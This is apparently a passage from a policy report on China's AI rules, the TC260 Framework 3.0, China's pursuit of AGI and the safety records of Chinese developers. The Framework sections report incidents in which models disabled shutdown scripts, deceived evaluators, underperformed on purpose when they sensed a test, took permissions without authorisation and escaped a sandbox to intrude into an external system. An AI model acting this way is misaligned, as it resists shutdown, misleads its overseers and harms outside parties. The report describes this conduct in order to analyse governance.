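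On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. It followed the OpenClaw craze, though the craze may not have caused it. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk, and sorts dangers by whether they come from the agent itself, its supply chain or its use. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and should keep the final say.

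These are sensible precautions, but the policy is also meant to get more agents into use. The purpose given in its opening lines, in the translation edited by Sinocism, is to carry out AI+ and promote agents' "standardized application and innovative development". It is only a policy document, as the Mondaq analysis points out. Companies can see from it where regulation is heading, but it is probably a weak basis for punishing anyone.

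A mandatory national standard would have more force. China had begun drafting one for agent safety by mid-September 2026. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. China has no general AI law, and the research into broader legislation that Sun Xiaobo mentioned in August is still some way from producing a bill.

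### What is in Framework 3.0

The dangers that most worry AI safety researchers appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. According to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft it under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes. "Inherent" risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. "Application" risks come from using AI, and now include agents and robots as separate categories, alongside AI's effect on cybersecurity. "Derivative" risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

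Some entries would surprise a Western safety researcher. For example, the drafters list as an inherent risk that "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This repeats the security minister's complaint about technological monopoly, but classes it as a flaw in AI's supply chain.

Other entries cover risks that would be familiar to AI researchers in San Francisco. One is behaviour that departs from expectations. The drafters write that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. They cite industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that realised they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse or covered up what they had done. In another reported case,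 a model broke out of its isolated environment to improve its test score and intruded into a real external system, which is what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

The preface also covers recursive self-improvement. The drafters write that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (the English version's wording), in which models optimise and improve themselves. They call for attention and vigilance over whether this will outrun people's ability to predict and control it. They don't say when the danger might arrive or propose a threshold at which a developer should stop.

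Each version of the framework has treated loss of control more concretely. Version 1.0, published in 2024, said it was impossible to rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists this last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. In 2025, version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The 2026 version keeps that principle and adds Xi's phrase about AI always remaining under human control. It also describes incidents that have already happened, in the same part of the document as ordinary faults like invented facts.

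This is good evidence that Chinese regulators and their advisers follow frontier safety research closely. Two weeks before the release, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, also called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

But the drafters also call innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance. They want regulators to set up sandboxes, controlled schemes in which companies can try new products with some room for error. On catastrophic risks, they propose only studying guidelines everyone could agree on. Nobody yet knows how to write good rules for self-improving AI, so this isn't necessarily complacent. Still, a developer could follow the document and train the most powerful model its chips allowed.

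### Grading risks and managing agents

The first version of the framework sorted risks without ranking them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a briefing by Europe's standards office in China, says the second version introduced five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these three criteria and puts the grading in a separate appendix.

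Two of the three criteria, where a system is used and how many people it reaches, suit a finished product better than a new model. A hospital can say where it will use a diagnostic system and on how many patients. A laboratory that has just trained a general-purpose model doesn't yet know either, and may never know if it publishes the weights. It can measure the model's capability, but the model might still get a low grade because it has no users or fixed purpose. Regulators could fix this by letting a dangerous enough capability determine the grade by itself.

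A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews compares the approach of the appendix on agents, the longest of the three, to personnel management. Under this approach, an organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person has to approve risky operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and stops any processes the agent left running. These controls would limit the damage from a confused or hijacked agent. They would be less reliable against an agent capable enough to steal credentials or hide its activity, as the models in the drafters' own examples did.

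In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the transcript of a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agrees that the framework isn't mandatory, but he calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That could matter a great deal in China, where a company has good reason to please the CAC before it files its next product. The framework is still weaker than a law, because a regulator in a hurry to see AI adopted can choose not to apply it.

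### A companion chatbot and a hacking model

Two imaginary products illustrate the gap between the binding rules and the guidance. One is a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner. The other is an open-weight frontier model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The chatbot's maker has to go through all the steps from training data to filing, because it offers a service to the public. It also has to follow the July 2026 rules on human-like services. The CAC's December 2025 draft of those rules would have required the provider to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours and have a human take over if someone talked about suicide. If anything went wrong, the CAC would know whom to call, and the provider could change the chatbot for everyone at once.

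How the rules apply to the hacking model is less clear. If its developer also runs a public chatbot in China on the same model, as big Chinese developers usually do, the chatbot needs the ordinary tests and filing, and Zhao notes that regulators can look into how the company trained the underlying model. But those tests mostly cover what the chatbot says, and skill at hacking isn't one of the 31 risks. It's also unclear whether posting weights for anyone to download counts as providing a service. A Chinese company that builds a public product on the downloaded weights takes on duties of its own, but a criminal who runs them on a private server won't file with the CAC.

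| | Companion chatbot | Open-weight hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The provider must pass content tests, submit a security assessment and file with the CAC | The same applies to any public chatbot the developer runs, but no clear duty covers the download |
| Dangers in the binding tests | Banned content, discrimination, harm to users | The same, with no specific test of hacking ability |
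| After release | The provider can change or withdraw the service | The developer can't change or recall the copies |
| What the guidance adds | Principles on dependence and human control | A warning that users can remove the safeguards |

Chinese regulators know about this problem. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that abuse of open-source models was already a growing concern in version 2.0. In version 3.0, TC260 states that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't repair every copy. It doesn't conclude that developers should keep their models closed, and it criticises closed models too, because outsiders can hardly audit safety rules that a company designs alone and doesn't disclose.

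The commerce ministry's proposed export controls might cover some of this, but they are meant to stop technology from leaving China. They would do little about a dangerous model that a company trained, used and lost control of inside the country.

Research and internal use are the larger gap. The generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Other rules cover research, including the ethics reviews that the science ministry and other bodies introduced in 2023, which apply to some highly autonomous systems. But suppose a Chinese company had been running the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The content tests and labels would have been irrelevant, because the models were being evaluated rather than offered to the public. The company might have broken the law once its models entered someone else's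 servers, but the CAC's pre-launch checks would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### Do the rules already do an evaluator's job?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies as a first step, followed by regulation, coordination among democracies and eventually agreements with China. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an article for The Conversation, Madeline Carr (2026) objects that this treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that America and its allies have yet to build. She points out that China already has an extensive set of rules, assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight. If she is right, Chinese officials may already be doing some of what Amodei wants evaluators to do.

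Chinese regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, and companies must assess public products before launching them. Binding rules already provide for both, while Amodei's evaluators are still a proposal. Chinese officials also want several layers of checks. Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped draft Framework 3.0, told 央广网 that the aim is to combine companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

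The two approaches differ in who checks a model and when. The evaluators Amodei proposes would have the same access as an employee while the company is building the model, and could test whether it had reached an agreed danger threshold. Zhao finds no equivalent in the Chinese rules, which give independent outsiders no continuing role inside a laboratory. TC260 recommends, but doesn't require, that developers check safety during training, and the developers do the checks themselves.

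The CAC isn't independent in Amodei's sense either, because it belongs to the Party-state and has signed plans to promote AI. It may well be tougher on a company than a friendly auditor, but it is likely to be toughest on what the Party cares about.

Carr has a strong point about products, because an American government that wanted compulsory checks on chatbots could learn from China's system, which has run for three years. Her point is weaker for the dangers Amodei was describing. A model can learn to deceive its testers or break out of its environment before it has any public users, and the Chinese rules do little at that stage.

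### Do they mainly protect political order?

China's AI rules address more than political risks, although critics often dismiss the whole system as censorship. Colville is right that political risks come first in the CAC's standard, but they make up only eight of the 31 it lists. The others deal with discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers that aren't reliable enough for uses such as medicine.

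The other regulations are just as mixed. In a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan called information control a central goal of all of the first three sets of rules, but he also found provisions with other aims. The rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, limit price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Labels on synthetic media both help people spot fraud and help the state trace rumours.

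Framework 3.0 also covers a mix of dangers. It has passages on deception and self-improvement, but OhmyNews notes that it also includes threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. The commentary contrasts this with the American debate, which starts from how powerful a model is. It suggests that China's list starts from anything that could disturb the state or society, and that an AI system that escapes human control is therefore one source of disorder among many.

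China's binding AI rules protect consumers as well as political order, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has put a lot of effort into both, so it is too simple to say that the rules mainly protect political order. But critics are right that the rules leave out other serious dangers. A company must test what a general chatbot says about politics before launching it in China, but no equally binding rule requires the company to test whether the model can attack a power grid or evade its operators.

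### Did regulation hold Chinese developers back?

In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that regulation and censorship would hold Chinese AI developers back. They concluded that the United States could regulate its own companies without losing its lead.

The prediction about China looks wrong so far. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Mint, counts 35 notable Chinese models in 2025 against 59 American ones, and describes the performance gap as "effectively closed". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese models months rather than years behind. The rules, whatever burden they imposed, didn't stop Chinese developers from catching up with most of the world and getting close to the leaders.

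The three authors were right that the rules burdened companies. Sheehan notes that testing requirements delayed some launches and pushed some companies out of generative AI altogether. The three also wrote a month before the CAC softened its April 2023 draft rules, and their forecast might have been more accurate if that draft had stood.

The gap in the rules probably helped Chinese developers as well. Because the CAC regulates services to the public, a laboratory can build the most capable model it can and deal with the censors only before releasing it. Censorship affects what a chatbot will discuss more than how well it writes code. Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got without the rules, and the shortage of chips makes it harder to guess. Their record shows that such rules don't cripple an AI industry, though the rules may still hold it back.

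Toner, Xiao and Ding thought that America could regulate AI without falling behind because China's own rules would slow it down. Sheehan now reaches much the same conclusion for nearly the opposite reason, that China has kept up despite its rules. His argument works best for rules like China's, which mostly apply to finished products. It is much weaker for inspections during training, since no Chinese developer has had to compete while an outside evaluator decided whether it was safe to continue training its next model.

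## Is China racing to build human-level AI?

China's rules don't limit how capable a model a lab can train, so how hard the country pushes to build more advanced AI depends mostly on what its leaders and companies want and what resources they have. Talk of AGI is a poor guide to either, because people who use the term may not take it seriously. Patrons of Shanghai's "AGI Bar", for example, joke that the whole thing is bubbles. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian suggests asking what "AGI" means and who "China" refers to before deciding how seriously China takes AGI.

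### Three claims in one

People who say that China is racing may mean that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI before America, that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, or that China is competing to get the most economic use out of AI. The state probably isn't racing America to AGI. At least one leading company, DeepSeek, seems to want AGI above everything else, and several others say they are working towards it. Hardly anyone disputes that China is competing over economic use.

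Wanting AGI is also different from racing to it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as doing frontier work mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. An actor that is racing would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to slow its competitors.

Beijing doesn't fit this definition well, since it delayed chatbot launches in 2023 until its rules were ready. It has taken steps that could slow American developers, such as its October 2025 controls on rare-earth magnets and the know-how for making them. But in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman thought Beijing might equally have wanted something to trade away at a coming summit, or leverage over unrelated matters such as Taiwan.

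Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count economic competition as a race because it has no finish line, just as there is no race for GDP. China is doing well in parts of this competition. By Froman's figures, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. A country could stay far ahead economically with models that fall well short of AGI.

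### The case for a race

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" American programme to race to and acquire AGI. The commission assumed that China was a rival in this race but did not establish that Beijing had a similar programme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress would then become so fast that a lead of a few months could decide which country dominated the world militarily. He wanted America to build a healthy lead, partly so that it could give up some of it to work on safety.

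His evidence concerned what China could do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as writing that China had a clear path to "putting up a very serious fight", and that the picture could change "if and when the CCP mobilizes". So by his own account, the Party had not yet mobilised for AGI in 2024. His argument requires only that China could join the race later, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it has already joined.

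The Jamestown Foundation (2025) makes a stronger case that the state itself wants AGI. It notes that local governments began AGI pilot projects in 2020, and that Shanghai had classified distinct branches of AGI by April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. Jamestown argues that deployment and frontier research support each other. Deployment earns money and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs reduce China's dependence on foreigners and open a path to AGI. On this view, analysts who call China's policy practical and application-first overlook the role of frontier research.

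In Wuhan, for example, deploying AI and pursuing AGI go together. According to CSET, developers there hope to achieve AGI by exposing AI to the whole range of human activity, so that using the system also improves it.

This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state support AGI research, but weaker evidence of a national race, because local governments follow the leadership's slogans, as they did with AI+. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is also ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. Qian says in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Beijing's use of the term in 2017 could safely be read as general-purpose AI.

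Qian thinks "AGI" in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 can no longer be read as meaning general-purpose large models. The plan treats the two separately, so the drafters must have meant something more ambitious. But the plan calls only for exploring "pathways toward" AGI, which doesn't suggest urgency, and its executive summary leaves AGI out. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is Silicon Valley slang for believing that AGI is near and will matter more than anything else.

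Xi has called for a nationwide mobilisation in AI. According to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, his aim at the April 2025 Politburo session was "self-reliance and self-strengthening". If China achieves this, it will have removed one of the main obstacles to racing later, whether or not Xi intends to race.

### The case that the race is an American story

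Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI development will reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is already acting on that idea.

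In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China doesn't yet seem determined to race. They believe a race could end with a rival ahead, a war, or humanity losing control of AI. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government has also been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

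In a March 2025 submission on AI policy, OpenAI warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). A company that wants light regulation has an obvious reason to write this.

However, a story can be true even if it comes from Americans with an interest in telling it. Rendall and colleagues also say that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public". This qualification matters because a secret programme would look much the same from outside. Their sources on China's conduct all date from April 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover DeepSeek's leaked investor meeting or the commerce ministry's October proposal to license exports of frontier models, though that proposal is still far from nuclear secrecy.

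In the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, recorded around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, Kyle Chan finds it hard to call the contest a race because the United States and China want different things from AI. He also believes that policymakers, like the companies, don't expect runaway self-improvement soon, so they concentrate on secure supply chains and wider adoption.

Matt Sheehan, speaking to Thompson, questions whether superintelligence would give China as much power as some American officials claim. Officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent say that China could use it to destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the US permanently subservient. Sheehan reports that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe. If Chinese leaders doubt it too, they have little reason to risk everything to build superintelligence first. Jordan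 Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, suggests in what he calls a hot take that American developers expect a post-AGI utopia because of the science fiction they read when they were young.

These readings explain the government's behaviour fairly well but are less convincing about companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin concedes that "one or two labs" in China may want AGI in the American way, an estimate that now looks too low.

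### What DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, met online for four hours with investors in the company's first outside funding round. Minutes and a supposed transcript of the meeting spread on the Chinese internet in July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when the financial outlet Yicai reported on them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang).

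The general message is probably genuine. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors AGI research would come before commercialisation. In June a source told the South China Morning Post that he had stressed AGI repeatedly at the meeting. According to Fortune (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, Liang suspended a further fundraising deal partly out of frustration at reports of his comments. That reaction would be odd, though not impossible, if the leaked comments were a complete forgery. These reports don't confirm any particular sentence or number in the leak.

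In the translation by Momentum Works, Liang says that DeepSeek builds its models first of all for its own use. Each model should help the staff develop the next one faster, which he calls the fastest route to AGI. For now the AI works only alongside people, but he is "quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI". This is an early form of recursive self-improvement.

He thinks the main missing piece is continual learning, the ability of a model to keep acquiring knowledge after its training ends. He says nobody has found a method that really works, and he expects general intelligence to follow easily once someone does. He thinks progress may become "non-linear" as AI speeds up AI research, though he doesn't expect a sudden jump. He sees no limit yet to what larger language models can do. The minutes seen by Yicai also include a self-evolving "singularity" stage on the way to AGI. This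 seems to conflict with his remark in the transcript that there is no critical point, so the exact wording of either document may not be reliable.

Liang's reported priorities reveal at least as much as his predictions. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the minutes, says that the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources go into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. The company had so little interest in its popular consumer chatbot that it considered shutting it down. The dangers of AGI did not come up during the four-hour meeting.

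But Liang doesn't sound hurried. His researchers reportedly seldom work overtime, and they choose their own projects for half of their working time. He wants to catch up with the Americans, but "wants AGI" still describes him better than "is racing to AGI" in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense.

### Other companies and self-improvement

Other Chinese companies besides DeepSeek also say they are pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, now calls AGI his company's primary objective. Moonshot says its goals are AGI and globalisation. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) records that Z.ai and Tsinghua University hosted a summit called AGI-Next in January 2026, where Moonshot's chief executive spoke alongside leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent.

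Some of this is marketing, so what the companies build is better evidence of their aims. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, for example, set out his path to AGI in an interview just before the company went public, and a grand goal helps to sell shares.

In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, claimed AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute claimed the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, though most engineers would say both were attempting it. She doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating code is useful to a software company whatever it believes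 about AGI.

Analysts who search Chinese documents for the word "AGI" can miss important work. But that work may not show that China is racing to build human-level AI, because a company that uses AI to write its code may only want cheaper code.

The effort shows signs of becoming more deliberate. South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap on self-improvement, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to it. Thompson notes a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without human intervention.

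Martin Chorzempa, the self-described outlier, cites this kind of evidence for taking the companies' AGI ambitions seriously. He adds that some companies say on earnings calls that they are trying to unleash self-improvement. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hardest alignment and security problems to the Americans and copy the solutions. His view looks less unusual after the leak. Chan agrees that Chinese companies work on self-improvement, so the two mainly disagree about how soon the companies expect it to produce results and how much they will risk on it.

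### A slower route through robots

Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from contact with the physical world. Qian uses Zhang Peng's description as her model. In it, a developer first builds a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge what is happening around it, then gives it hands and feet. The system predicts what an action will do, carries it out, and learns from the result to improve its next prediction.

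The prediction step needs a "world model", which simulates how a scene will change after an action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Alibaba's Wu argues that text alone can't complete the loop, because it contains only what people have already expressed. A robot that drops a cup gets information nobody had to write down. To collect this sort of data, Chinese local governments are paying for robot "boot camps", where hundreds of machines practise everyday tasks, some under human remote control.

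A loop like this would run much more slowly than one made entirely of software. Robots break, and they can't practise a movement millions of times overnight as a program can in simulation. If AGI requires physical experience, people will have more time to notice that a system is becoming dangerous.

The idea has reached China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. He defines AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising fields, which includes robots and groups of cooperating agents, resembles the lists in earlier speeches by Chinese AI scientists. But Qian suspects that officials who support robotics are thinking mainly of a shrinking workforce, and that scientists describe their AGI research in AI+ terms to win support.

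She also thinks China's circumstances have shaped the theory. China has few advanced chips but many factories, so it is convenient to believe that AGI depends on robots and real-world data. It is equally convenient for American developers, who have plenty of chips, to believe that AGI depends on chips.

Liang's reported views don't fit this picture. He considers world models peripheral and puts robots last, after AI has learned to improve itself. The Chinese developer that seems most committed to AGI is therefore following a route much closer to San Francisco's. Qian doesn't claim a Chinese consensus, and she notes that Z.ai treats coding agents as central, even though Zhang Peng talks about hands and feet. Her account describes a large part of Chinese science but offers little reassurance about the companies nearest the frontier.

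### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI range from almost nothing to more than a year, largely because people measure different things.

| Estimate | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3% | Graylin, interviewed by CFR | Difference in scores on standard tests |
| 12–18 months | Liang, in the minutes reported by Zhang | DeepSeek's own guess at its lag behind leading American companies |
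| One-twentieth | Liang, in the same minutes | Compute DeepSeek needed for comparable results |
| $50–80 billion against more than $1 trillion | Graylin, in the same interview | Rough yearly spending on AI in China and America |

The first two figures can both be right. If a test is easy for the best models of both countries, a model that is a year behind may score almost as well as the leader. A harder test may show a larger gap. According to Froman, America's standards institute found in the autumn of 2025 that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 by 20% on software engineering and by far more on some cybersecurity tests. Those models are now old, but the size of the measured gap still depends on the test.

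The compute gap is wider and probably matters more for the next generation. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. He said the world's largest models use roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, while China's most advanced use tens of billions. DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), but he told investors that spending all of it on computing power wouldn't be enough to train a model of the largest size.

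DeepSeek can make up for some of this with better engineering, as its one-twentieth figure suggests. But it publishes much of its work, so American labs can use the same methods on far more chips. If automated research starts to speed up progress, the country with more chips can run more automated researchers, and a gap of months could grow. Liang hopes to reduce DeepSeek's gap to between three and six months, but his plan depends on the leaders not pulling away first.

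### Too few chips or too little ambition?

China spends much less on AI than America, but spending alone doesn't show whether this is by choice. People who doubt that China is racing often take it as a sign of different priorities, while Froman writes more cautiously that China has taken another course "by choice or by necessity".

Low spending barely helps an analyst tell whether Chinese developers have little interest in AGI or want it badly but can't get the chips, because both explanations predict it. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking the two equally likely, and puts the chance of low spending at 90% if developers have little interest and 85% if they want AGI but lack chips. After learning that spending is low, the analyst should put the probability of little interest at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic pair would give a similar result.

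How companies use additional chips should help show whether they are pursuing AGI. A developer that wants AGI would use many of them for larger training runs and research, while one that mainly wants sales would use them to serve customers. DeepSeek should provide a test soon, since most of its computing hardware had reportedly arrived in the two months before the minutes leaked. The H200 sales that Washington allowed could provide another. The results may be hard to interpret, because even a company devoted to AGI needs customers to pay for the research, and training agents involves running a model many times as well as adjusting it.

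Analysts can also look at how companies divide the resources they already have. DeepSeek puts most of its resources into research and has assigned half of its core researchers to labelling training data, according to Liang. He himself provided 20 billion yuan of the new funding. He also reportedly said that his rivals need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". If that is true, the company is willing to take legal risks to get more compute. On this evidence, a shortage of resources explains DeepSeek's modest spending much better than a lack of ambition does.

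By the same method, the state, by contrast, does not seem to be racing. A government that was racing with too few chips would want to pool them, and nobody seems to be doing that. Huawei reportedly allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies. Graylin says a food-delivery company used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that had apparently begun as its founder's side project. A chip shortage doesn't explain why China would allow that. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were building basic models and spreading resources thin.

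Beijing clearly wants DeepSeek to do well, but the company's funding also shows that Beijing isn't treating it as a Manhattan Project. A national AI investment fund took part in DeepSeek's funding round, so Liang's reported remark that the government "won't give me a single cent" can't be literally true. But Liang was the largest investor, although earlier reports had predicted that a different state fund would lead the round.

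Some of China's apparent restraint is weak evidence about whether it is racing, because a racing government would also want to avoid waste. For example, the Five-Year Plan tries to stop local officials from spending money on data centres that nobody needs. DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan links this to a wider push for efficiency, which also includes moving businesses onto large public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's.

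Western observers have been overconfident about this before. The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* lists failed predictions, including one that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with America on AGI. Today's lack of state urgency could also be temporary. If Qian is right that the chip shortage has influenced what Chinese researchers believe about AGI, a better supply of chips could change those beliefs as well as budgets. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could convince Beijing that it has to join one. An order from Beijing to take chips from companies like the food-delivery firm and give them to a single AGI project would be strong evidence that it had joined.

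## How carefully do Chinese developers handle dangerous capabilities?

A company can build a dangerous model without racing to AGI. Nearly every AI company wants a model that programs well, and such a model will probably also be good at finding flaws in other people's software. A careful developer would test for such abilities before release, add safeguards, hold the model back if the safeguards failed, and act quickly when an outsider reported a problem. China's binding rules require little of this, so these precautions depend mostly on the companies.

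### What the companies have promised

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It was the only company from mainland China among the first sixteen signatories. Each signatory promised to publish, by the next summit in early 2025, a framework for handling severe risks. Each would define in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

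Two years later, Z.ai still had no published framework. Neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, has experts grade nine AI companies for the index. One of those experts dismissed the safety commitments that companies sign as "generic and used only as a reference".

The domestic pledge of December 2024 had more Chinese signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance. It proposed a testing system for models in development that included "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers. Alex Colville objects in an article for the China Media Project that the CAC's standard also requires red-teaming, but uses the term in a political sense. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard,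 treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible terrorism or extremism. A company could red-team a model thoroughly in this sense without learning whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

Colville's criticism shows that the pledge is weak evidence of care, but not that Chinese companies test only for politics, since he accepts that they have safety benchmarks of their own. In September 2025, for example, the South China Morning Post cited an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and offensive hacking, but doesn't publish the results. If this is right, DeepSeek is more careful than its public record suggests. But outsiders can't tell how good the tests are, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

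The safety guidance that the companies publish is mostly general. According to Mint, DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development. It advises users of its agents to restrict the agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and have a human approve significant operations. Alibaba's principles for Qwen include reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. This guidance is sensible, but in Mint's account none of it includes a level of danger at which the company would stop.

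### Grades for nine companies

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey. The table gives the overall grades and scores (an A is worth 4.0), along with the results for the four areas that matter most here.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
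|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

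All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities, while the top three American companies score far higher. Below those three, a company's country doesn't predict its grade well. Elon Musk's xAI scores lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba, and France's Mistral comes last. Z.ai and Alibaba also score higher than Meta on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents.

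The grades partly measure openness. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little, and only Z.ai of the three Chinese companies answered the survey. Tests that DeepSeek reportedly keeps secret would not raise its grade. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a policy view rather than a safety practice.

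The institute tried to be fair to the Chinese companies by giving the reviewers an explanation of Chinese law alongside the evidence. The reviewers still called it "complete passivity" to leave the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance. This seems right, since the CAC's compulsory tests don't cover hacking or weapons.

The index doesn't grade Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance, and its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the summer's most capable Chinese models came out.

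### What American testers found in GLM-5.2

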